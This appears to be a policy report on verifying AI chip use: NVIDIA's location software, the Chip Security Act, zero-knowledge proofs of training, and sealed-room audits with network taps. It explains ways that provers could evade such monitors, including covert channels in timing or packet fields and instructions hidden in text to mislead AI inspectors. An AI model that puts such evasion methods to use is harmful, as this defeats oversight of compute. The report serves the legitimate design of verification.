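NVIDIA began demonstrating location software privately in late 2025. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, customers could choose whether to install the software, which would estimate a chip's position from delays in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. That December, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a service that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips. Infobae reports that NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country the chips were in, but that the company would not say whether it could help against smuggling.

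The service depends on a software agent that customers install. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, says the agent reads power consumption, temperature, hardware condition, system configuration and network delay. The chip signs this data with its factory-installed credentials, and the agent sends it to NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA and BIS can then check whether the chips are still in the data centre named on the export licence.

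This is more information than a ping provides. Power use and configuration help an operator find failing chips, but they may also give some indication of what the chips are doing. The classifiers in Ansari's survey used power, among other measurements, to recognise AI training. An operator that installs Fleet Intelligence to prove where its chips are therefore also sends NVIDIA information about how they run.

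Security also depends on which side measures the delay. If NVIDIA's server sends a fresh number and times the signed reply, the owner cannot shorten the measured delay. If the agent measures it on the owner's machine, the owner might falsify the figure before the chip signs it, and the signature would prove only which chip signed it. IAPS notes that either side could start the exchange and that the choice may have security implications.

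Accounts differ on which chips can take part. According to CafeF, every NVIDIA data-centre chip leaves the factory with a suitable certificate. TRT World reported that the location feature would come first to the Blackwell generation, and that NVIDIA was still exploring support for the older Hopper and Ampere chips. Nertney's description shows that the H100, a Hopper chip, already has an identity key and can sign reports, so for Hopper, at least, the remaining obstacle is probably software.

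On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and that NVIDIA says it already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a substantial number, but much smaller than the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled into China over two years. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites to confirm that its products are still there.

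Some sellers may welcome Fleet Intelligence if it makes exports easier. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that new US export rules had added compliance requirements for honest customers. He said he would adopt the tool if it helped those customers get approval to buy chips.

A government using this system would depend on NVIDIA for much of its evidence, and NVIDIA profits from the sales. Freedom Bunker relays a Bloomberg report that NVIDIA's disclosures to the US government about its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, fell about 50,000 chips short. The United States is investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Regulators could rely less on NVIDIA by running some landmark servers themselves and keeping their own timing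 records.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement rather than a company policy. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). One sponsor, Bill Foster, is an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, he argued that the technology was readily available and that NVIDIA had already built much of it into its chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

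In June 2026 Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding the act to the annual defence bill. His text would cover advanced data-centre chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, but not chips in the United States. It would let the Commerce Department accept several kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
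- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

The "attestations" in the second option are statements by companies, not reports signed by chips. Commerce could therefore carry out the act without requiring privileged access to any chip. The CAIS Action Fund, the policy arm of the Center for AI Safety, presents this flexibility as an advantage, partly because audits would work for data centres with no outside connection, which a ping cannot reach.

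Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds the options too loose. The bill calls only for "periodic" audits, not random ones, and an operator who knows when an inspection is coming could move incriminating equipment first. Rehman disclaims any legal experience and read a version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, but Huizenga's text also uses "periodic". Commerce could fix the problem by making unannounced visits a condition of accepting audits.

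Rehman also objects to the deadlines. Under Huizenga's text they run from the day the act becomes law:

| Time after enactment | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism on covered exports |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |

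If the act became law in December 2026 with these dates unchanged, the first requirement could come as late as December 2027. Commerce could then take up to two years after each later assessment to impose stronger mechanisms, so the first of those might not come until the end of 2030.

The wording of the main requirement also changed between March and June. The committee's version required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's version ties the requirement to the recommendations in Commerce's own report, which gives the department more control over how demanding the rule will be. Commerce could also waive any part of the act if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and met a further test concerning foreign chips. It would have to consult three other departments first, and give Congress 30 days'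 notice and a quantitative justification.

The act's supporters stress that it does not call for a kill switch. Under Huizenga's text, nothing in the act may be construed to direct Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. The act also may not be read as requiring a location mechanism that involves physical changes to the hardware. The clause limits what the act orders Commerce to do but does not forbid manufacturers to build such functions, and a neighbouring clause preserves the government's other enforcement powers.

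Commerce could still keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and others in the supply chain to provide the information for it. The final rule could also require companies, after a reasonable time for repairs, to notify BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, including when there were signs of tampering.

By early December 2026 the act was close to passage but not yet law. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved its inclusion in the final defence bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. Eastland, reporting for Bloomberg, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, and cited people familiar with the talks who said the three measures had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for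 half a century. A previous chip-export measure, the Gain AI Act, had been included in the 2025 defence bill at an earlier stage, but negotiators dropped it after NVIDIA lobbied against it with White House support.

### Whether location checks are feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster has since recalled in an interview with MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

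Foster, a sponsor of the act, acknowledged that the representatives never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not answer the magazine's request for comment. Former congressional staff remember the company saying the opposite, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker. They said NVIDIA told them in 2025 that the location requirement couldn't be met, that it would take entirely new technology, and that smugglers could easily fool the result. NVIDIA's lobbyists also warned that tracking would create security weaknesses, a concern related to the company's public campaign that year against backdoors and kill switches.

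There is better evidence than anyone's memory of these meetings. The CAIS Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and adds that working prototypes already run on H100 chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the chips already have the communication hardware, so NVIDIA would only need to issue a firmware update. NVIDIA later decided to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that it could not locate its chips at all.

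NVIDIA has shown that it can collect location evidence from many cooperating customers. This does not establish how well the system would work against an owner who tampers with the chip or its key, and the company's warning about spoofing could still prove correct. Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. Fleet Intelligence could now supply some of the missing evidence if outsiders are allowed to test it. If pings work poorly, the act would still be workable because Commerce could rely on inspections instead.

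Some opponents doubt that location is worth knowing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore data centre, which might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location ping would look equally reassuring in both cases. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued separate rules to stop companies getting around export controls by renting chips remotely. As Martin reports, the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, countries that the department considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion.

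## The case for zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier can know where a chip is without knowing what it computed. FlexHEG would monitor the computation with a second processor that both sides have to trust, and supporters of zero-knowledge proofs want to replace most of that trust with mathematical proof. The developer would train on its own machines, keep its model and data private, and send the verifier a file proving that the training followed the declared procedure. The verifier could check the file on an ordinary computer and would never need control of the developer's chips.

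### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof concerns a public statement and a private "witness", the information that makes the statement true. Say a developer publishes a fingerprint of its model and claims that the model scores 83 per cent on a public test. The witness is the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, define four properties that the proof must have:

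- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest developer can produce a proof that an honest verifier accepts.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that the verifier accepts.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns that the claim is true and nothing else about the weights.
- **Succinctness:** as the calculation gets larger, the size of the proof and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the calculation does.

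Cryptographers establish zero knowledge by showing that a program without the weights could generate messages that no practical test can tell apart from the real ones. The verifier therefore can't learn anything about the weights from the real messages. Soundness in most practical systems assumes that the developer has limited computing power and can't break the underlying cryptography.

A verifier can check a calculation without repeating it. Freivalds' algorithm, for example, checks the multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C. The verifier picks a random column of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C × r. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 3 million multiplications, whereas computing C in the usual way takes a billion. If C contains an error, the two results will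 almost certainly differ, because the developer had to commit to C before seeing r. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random tests and also hide the matrices from the verifier.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

These tests only work if the developer can't change its numbers after learning what the verifier will check. The developer therefore publishes a commitment to them first. A commitment has to be binding, so that nobody can later open it to different data, and hiding, so that it doesn't reveal the data. A hash alone may not hide data that a verifier can guess, because the verifier could hash the guess and compare. Hiding commitments avoid this by mixing in a secret random number.

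A Merkle tree commits to a large collection of data while letting the developer open one item at a time. With four batches of training data, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

1. The developer hashes each batch, giving a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes a and b together to get p, and c and d together to get q.
3. It hashes p and q together to get the "root", and publishes only the root.

If the verifier later asks for batch C, the developer sends C along with d and p. The verifier hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get q, and combines p with q. If the result matches the published root, the developer has not replaced C. The verifier never sees the other three batches.

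Doubling the number of items adds only one hash to this check, so a tree with a billion items needs about 30 hashes. The developer can also run the check inside a zero-knowledge proof, and so prove something about batch C without showing the batch to the verifier.

### Why earlier systems stopped short of frontier training

Researchers have built proofs for fairly large language models, but mostly for inference. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proves that a model with committed, hidden weights produced a particular output. Training is harder to prove because the software also has to calculate corrections and update the weights after each prediction. *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, from the University of Waterloo, describes a system that proves single updates of a small network. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses LoRA fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with relatively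 little computation by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The system is now called VeriLoRA.

| System | What one proof covers | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Waterloo | One training update | 10 million parameters | About 1 minute |
| *zkLLM* | One prediction pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 12 to 13 minutes |
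| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step on one data sample | 13 billion | About 250 seconds, plus up to 554 seconds for commitments |

Each of these proofs covers a tiny part of a training run. Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion training tokens would fill about 7.6 billion inputs of the size used in *zkLLM*, which reported a proving time of 803 seconds per input for one 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 16,000 chips would need about 12 years to prove the predictions alone, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 30 times larger than that model. *zkLLM* said that extending such proofs to the training of language models "may pose insurmountable challenges".

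Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), report that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 5 × 10^5. If that means 500,000 times the cost of training, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

Earlier systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. Proof systems do exact arithmetic in a finite field, a set of whole numbers that wraps around at a prime, as a clock does at 12. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. If a chip kept three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice would give 1,000, because each sum would round back down. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The order of the additions can therefore change the answer on a chip,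 which can't happen in a finite field.

Earlier systems get around this by converting the model to whole numbers and proving the converted version. This does little harm for inference. In *zkLLM*'s tests, the conversion raised one 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, from 12.06 to 12.07. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the difference between the original and converted computations unacceptable for training, because the verifier wants to know that the chips performed a particular sequence of operations. Rounding differences in one step also carry over into every later step.

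*Jolt Atlas* (2026) explains that functions such as softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, often account for most of the computation needed for a proof unless the proof can look up their values in a prepared table. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that using fewer bits per number or smaller tables did not necessarily reduce the computation in proportion. Published speeds can also be partly projections. *NanoZK* (2026), which splits inference proofs by layer, measured complete blocks of a model only at small sizes and projected the result for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

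The newest system, an October 2026 protocol by Liang and colleagues, tests only the finished model. The verifier chooses a measure, such as prediction error or a safety score, and the developer commits to the final weights. The verifier chooses the test text only after that, so the developer can't tune the model to it. The developer then proves the model's score. Because this takes a single evaluation, the computation required does not depend on how long the training lasted.

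Liang and colleagues give proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They calculated these times by adding up separate benchmarks of the main operations, run on synthetic numbers. Their system still converts the model to whole numbers. The 131-second figure is for 512 tokens, a quarter of the length in *zkLLM*, so the improvement per token is modest. Such a proof could support a rule that a model must pass a certain test before release, but it would not reveal how much compute or what data the developer used to train the model.

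### Checking a sample of a training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do want to verify the training itself, but they don't try to prove all of it. In their June 2026 proposal, the developer records the run as it happens and later proves the parts that a verifier selects at random. The protocol is for dense pre-training, the main training run of a model that uses all its parameters for every token:

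1. **Prior commitment.** The developer publishes a hash that fixes the training specification, the dataset and the initial weights. The specification covers the model's design, the order of the data and the rounding rules, and it stays private. The developer can also commit to limits, such as a maximum number of operations. The verifier then picks random items from the dataset, and the developer proves one full training step on them, which ties the commitment to a real computation.
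2. **Deterministic training.** Chips working in parallel normally add numbers in whatever order they become available, so two identical runs can round differently. The developer fixes the order so that repeating a step gives exactly the same bits.
3. **Running commitments.** At every step, the developer's software hashes six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model. It publishes their Merkle roots in a chain, so that nobody can change an earlier entry unnoticed.
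4. **Network observation.** A network tap independently hashes the traffic between servers. Without it, the developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.
5. **Random challenge.** Before training, the verifier commits to a secret random number. Once the record is complete and the verifier has signed it, the verifier reveals the number, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check.
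6. **Re-run.** The developer loads the stored weights for each chosen step and repeats the calculation to recover the intermediate results.
7. **Proof.** The developer runs a public checking program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves it ran a program correctly. The program compares the recovered numbers with the commitments and recalculates the chosen entries. Only the proof, about 200 kilobytes, goes to the verifier.

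The paper's small example is a two-layer network split between two servers. The first server multiplies its input by its weights, replaces negative results with zero, and sends the output to the second. Suppose the verifier asks about the number in one row and column of that output. The proof has to show that the input row and the weights match their Merkle roots, that multiplying them gives the committed result, and that the same number appears in the right place in the message the tap recorded. A developer who changed the number afterwards would fail at least one of these checks.

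The proof represents each floating-point number as whole numbers for its sign, digits and exponent. It then checks that these follow the chip's rules for multiplying, adding and rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 constraints, or equations in the proof, for each multiplication and addition.

The checking program can't use Freivalds' algorithm, because it adds numbers in a different order from the chip and would reject honestly computed results. The program has to recalculate entries one at a time instead. In one of Llama 3.1 405B's matrix multiplications, each entry takes 16,384 multiplications and additions, which require about 1.5 million constraints to prove. Checking all 33.6 million entries would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints, while checking 4,605 of them takes about 7 × 10^9. Most of the claimed saving over earlier estimates therefore comes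 from checking fewer entries, which gives correspondingly weaker assurance.

This design gives the verifier much less power over the chips than flexHEG or a licensing scheme would. If the verifier owns the tap, it needs no key that could update or disable a chip. Its most sensitive secret is probably the random number. A developer who stole that number before the record was complete could confine any cheating to places the verifier wouldn't check, but the theft would not let anyone read the model or stop the data centre. An easier version of the protocol runs the tap's functions on a network card with signed firmware. This version again requires some trust in a manufacturer and, according to the paper, is weaker against well-resourced attackers.

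### Measured and projected costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their cost estimates on a hypothetical $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Only the first figure below comes from an experiment on a complete training step.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% overhead | Measured on Llama 7B with eight H100 chips |
| Running commitments | 0.5–1.5% overhead | Projected for optimised software; a simpler version adds 1.6–3.3% |
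| Storing weights for the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Calculated from 81 terabytes of data |
| Total for the developer | About 2–10% | Sum of the items above |
| Proving one full step | About 7 hours on 1,024 chips, or $14,000 | Projected from assumed proving speeds |
| A mix of challenges over a whole run | About $326,000, or 0.33% | Projected |
| Deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | The authors' forecast |

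The measured overhead rose with the amount of text the model processed at once, from 1.6 per cent for sequences of 2,048 tokens to 3.9 per cent for 4,096 and 8.2 per cent for 8,192. Longer sequences would probably raise it further, since most of the overhead comes from attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other.

The experiment also used only one way of dividing the work among chips. Developers of the largest models often also split individual layers across the chips in a server. When the authors tested deterministic settings for this kind of splitting, communication speed fell by 64 to 89 per cent. The authors think overlapping communication with computation would hide much of the delay, and that custom software could remove it, but they haven't tested either on a full run.

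The proving costs are less certain. The number of constraints, estimated at 90, could be anywhere from 50 to 150, and the authors warn that their assumed speed of a million constraints per second per chip may be optimistic. At 150 constraints and half a million per second, proving a full step would cost about $47,000, more than three times the original estimate.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction f of the training steps is false and the verifier checks k steps at random. Each check misses the false steps with probability 1 − f, so all of them miss with probability:

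chance of missing the fraud = (1 − f)^k

If 1 per cent of steps are false and the verifier makes 300 checks, the chance of missing every false step is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the verifier catches the fraud about 95 per cent of the time. The length of the run hardly matters as long as the false fraction stays the same. But if only ten steps in a million are false, 300 checks catch the fraud about 0.3 per cent of the time. The figures in the table hold only if checking a false step always reveals that it is false.

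| False steps | Caught with 300 checks | Caught with 1,000 checks | Caught with 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 1% | 9.5% |

If a fraction f of the training steps are false, a verifier needs about 3 ÷ f random checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching the fraud. For ten false steps in a million, that is roughly 300,000 checks.

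Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also report that checking 4,605 entries of a matrix leaves only a 10^−20 chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of them. That figure applies only to the matrix being checked, and the verifier must still select a step that contains an error. If 1 per cent of the run is false and the verifier samples 1,000 steps, they put the chance of missing every false step at about 4.3 × 10^−5. They describe the protocol as able to detect large-scale cheating, but not to guarantee that every step was correct.

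The $326,000 plan includes proofs of ten full steps, which would catch a run with 1 per cent false steps only about 10 per cent of the time. It also includes 10,600 narrower challenges, but each would catch a false step only if it landed on the falsified part. In what the paper calls the generic worst case, the verifier would need 500 to 1,000 challenges costing $7 million to $14 million. That is 7 to 14 per cent of the training budget, so the single-digit estimate for the total holds only if the verifier checks less thoroughly.

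Rules on total compute are cheaper to verify, because exceeding a limit by much requires cheating on a large scale. If a model were larger than declared, its weights would not fit the committed tree, and if the run had extra steps, the tap would record more rounds of traffic than declared. If a developer trained on twice the declared data, half the steps would use undeclared data, and seven random checks would catch this more than 99 per cent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit in this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000. Sampling is weakest against a developer who slips a small amount of prohibited data into a run, because this might need far fewer false steps.

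### What the protocol does not yet cover

The protocol leaves out several methods that developers now use to train their most capable models. One is mixture-of-experts, in which a "router" sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. The router selects these parts during training, so the developer can't list every calculation in advance and would have to commit to the selections as well. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add this to the protocol without redesigning it, but they have not worked out how much overhead it would add.

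Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at a task, raises a similar problem because the training data doesn't exist when the run begins. The proof would have to cover how the model generated each attempt and how the developer scored it. The paper suggests starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed rule can determine whether an answer is correct.

The protocol also doesn't cover runs spread across several data centres, and the tap can't see traffic between chips inside the same server, so there is no independent record of work that stays there. The paper suggests that trusted execution on the chip might eventually fill this gap, but the verifier would then depend on the chip's own security again. Even complete proofs for a declared run would not rule out another run on machines the verifier doesn't know about, and the result still depends on correct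 proof software and truthful inputs.

Accidental hardware errors are another difficulty. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting a fault, about once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 10 million chip-hours, so it might contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. Nobody can tell from a single event whether it was an accident or a deliberate change. A verifier who treated every mismatch as fraud could therefore accuse an honest developer, but allowing for some errors would let a dishonest developer hide false steps among them.

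The proposal lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the step in training that calculates corrections to the model. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in the chip's own floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a first target of a model with at least a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and say they would have to redesign the protocol if they met a fundamental obstacle there. Their 36-month forecast, to mid-2029, depends on researchers in several fields making progress on these problems at the same time.

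## The case for outside monitors that neither side has to trust

A verifier could also check a computation by running it again. This requires no new cryptography, but it means loading the prover's model and data onto a computer, and rival states are unlikely to agree on whose computer to use. Cankaya's system overview, a 2026 working paper published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes using several computers. Devices outside the AI chips would record evidence of the chips' work. Computers supplied by the prover, the verifier and a third party would then examine samples of that evidence in a sealed room.

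Cankaya thinks a chip that two rival states would both trust is almost impossible to build and should be a low priority for researchers. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. This sabotage adds no circuits and is very hard to find, even with an electron microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey that found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is good enough against a highly capable adversary.

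In Cankaya's system, each side therefore trusts only the computers it has built itself. The shared parts are simple optical devices, such as fibre splitters. A fibre splitter is made of strands of glass fused together so that one beam of light becomes two copies of the same signal. Inspectors can examine the splitter under a microscope, and it contains no software that could hide a fault.

The system also assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden. A state that was willing to break the agreement openly could just unplug the monitors. A covert cheat has to get past every check every time, whereas the verifier needs to catch only one violation. Cheating stops being worthwhile when:

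chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If a state would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it hoped to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10 per cent should deter it.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the verifier's job into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the prover described its declared work truthfully, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

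| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they ran | States may distrust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate the total work done, and trusted computers repeat samples of it | The estimates are imprecise |
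| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially, perhaps for a reward | A small, loyal group might keep the secret |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

A cheater would probably exploit whichever task the verifier did worst, so the arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest part. Cankaya's system addresses the first three tasks, mainly with network taps and repeated computation. States would need other layers to find hidden data centres.

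The layers that rely on people need little new technology, and they make the technical layers harder to defeat. A large AI project can involve many people who might talk. The paper that introduced GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Any engineers who helped a state tamper with taps would add to the number of people who might talk. But a state could limit a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and AI that automates research could make that team even smaller.

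### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an agreement lets companies run only approved models and bans some uses of them. A customer sends a question to a chatbot, and the verifier later audits the answer. In Cankaya's system, the recording runs all the time:

1. The question enters a group of AI servers over a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap receives both as part of a stream of bytes, mixed with file transfers and other customers' traffic.
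2. The tap hashes the stream in small groups of packets without interpreting the contents.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre with a splitter, so the prover and the verifier receive the same ones. Each side notes when they arrive. The tap sends no times of its own, because their last digits could hide a message.
4. The prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the tap sent nothing else.
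5. The prover stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that links the hashes to particular pieces of work.

The hashes now commit the prover to its records. The audit might happen days or years afterwards:

6. The verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its selection into the sealed room over a one-way link.
7. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the work.
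8. At least three separate groups of computers check the traffic against the hashes and reassemble the question and answer. The prover trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
9. Each group runs the model on the question, compares the result with the recorded answer, and checks whether the model and its use were allowed.
10. The groups compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short answer in an agreed format goes to both sides. It might contain only the hashes that passed, or point to the hashes of suspicious data.

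If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the audit. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the two sides investigate whether the prover lied or there was a technical fault. If the computers produce different results from each other, the two sides also investigate, and nothing leaves the room.

Random sampling works here as it does for training proofs, so the number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all pass a check that would expose any violation, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the requests broke the rules. Up to 17 million forbidden requests a day could still fall within that limit, so the system is much better at limiting large-scale misuse than at catching a few dangerous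 requests.

Old records also become more useful as inspection software improves, because a cheating prover has to fool both today's software and whatever the verifier might run on the same records in five years. But some questions will still require judgement. Software can easily check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation counts as forbidden weapons research is harder. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for this, although a prover might hide instructions in the text to mislead them.

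### Getting the same answer twice

The audit needs the repeated computation to match the original exactly, down to the chips' rounding. Cankaya argues that the prover can make this possible by recording the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes while the model is running, so the prover has to log just one extra whole number at each step.

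With this information, a different kind of computer can reproduce the original chip's rounding, which is useful because the groups of computers in the sealed room should share as few parts as possible. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, using proof-of-concept software that had not been optimised for speed.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related system that can tolerate some mismatch. The verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts each piece of the output. Better predictions leave less room to hide the results of a secret job in the output. The paper sketches a plan for a prototype.

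Large models also need powerful AI chips, which neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer control each untrusted chip. The small computer gives the chip the question but withholds the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip can't copy the answer and has to do the computation to produce a match.

### Challenging a machine's memory

Taps record what enters and leaves a group of servers. Memory pinging, which Cankaya treats as an optional addition, checks what data the servers hold. The verifier asks for a random piece of the data the prover claims to have in memory and times the reply. As with location pings, a machine can't answer before it has the data.

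| Where the data is | Approximate time to fetch it |
|---|---|
| The server's own memory | 70 to 200 nanoseconds |
| Another server's memory | 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds |
| A very fast solid-state drive | 3,000 to 6,000 nanoseconds |

The verifier can also use pings to check that a machine has no spare memory for a hidden model. It fills the machine's memory with random data, which the prover can't compress, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces. If the prover has moved some of the data elsewhere to make room, the replies for those pieces should arrive late.

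Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. The servers could do little other work during either process. The timing differences are also very small, and according to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can use them to tell one server's memory from another's.

### How each side is protected

The verifier's taps handle the prover's confidential traffic, so the prover has to know exactly what they send out. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests making the taps simple enough for people to inspect physically and leaving the complicated checks to separate computers. The splitter on the outgoing fibre lets the prover check every outgoing bit against its own calculation.

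A malicious tap could still send the correct hashes while hiding a message in their timing or in the wavelength of the light. To prevent this, the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and resends it as new light, in batches or at random intervals. The prover could use this step to alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the resent signal to the verifier's device for comparison.

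The verifier worries instead that the prover will run a secret job and smuggle out the results. Network messages contain fields, such as port numbers, that the sender can often choose freely and could use as a code. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose overwrites these fields with random numbers. Each side commits to a value before seeing the other's, and the two values together determine the random numbers, so neither side can choose them. The device can't do much about secret messages coming in, because customers can write whatever they like in their questions.

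Information might also escape through radio signals or the building's power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much more practical to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At 1 kilobit per second, a prover could send out about 10.8 megabytes a day. Copying out the 810 or so gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would then take roughly 205 years, so the limit would stop a prover from stealing a large model. But 10.8 megabytes can hold nearly two million words of plain text, so the prover might still be able to use a large model secretly and send out the answers.

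The sealed room protects both sides by comparing the outputs of three computers. If the verifier's computer put part of the prover's model into its report, the report would not match the other two, and nothing would leave the room. If the prover's computer approved a forbidden request, the verifier's computer would reject it. An attacker would have to corrupt all three computers in the same way, which is much harder if they have different chips and software.

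A corrupted machine could still communicate by causing disagreements on purpose. It might signal a 0 by letting an audit pass and a 1 by making it fail. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter, because the machines in this room handle model weights and customer data. The two sides would have to agree on how many faults should trigger an investigation.

### The nuclear precedent

Inspectors of nuclear warheads have faced much the same problem. Radiation measurements can help show that an object is a real warhead, but they can also reveal its design. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, which analyse the measurements inside a closed system and show the inspector only the result.

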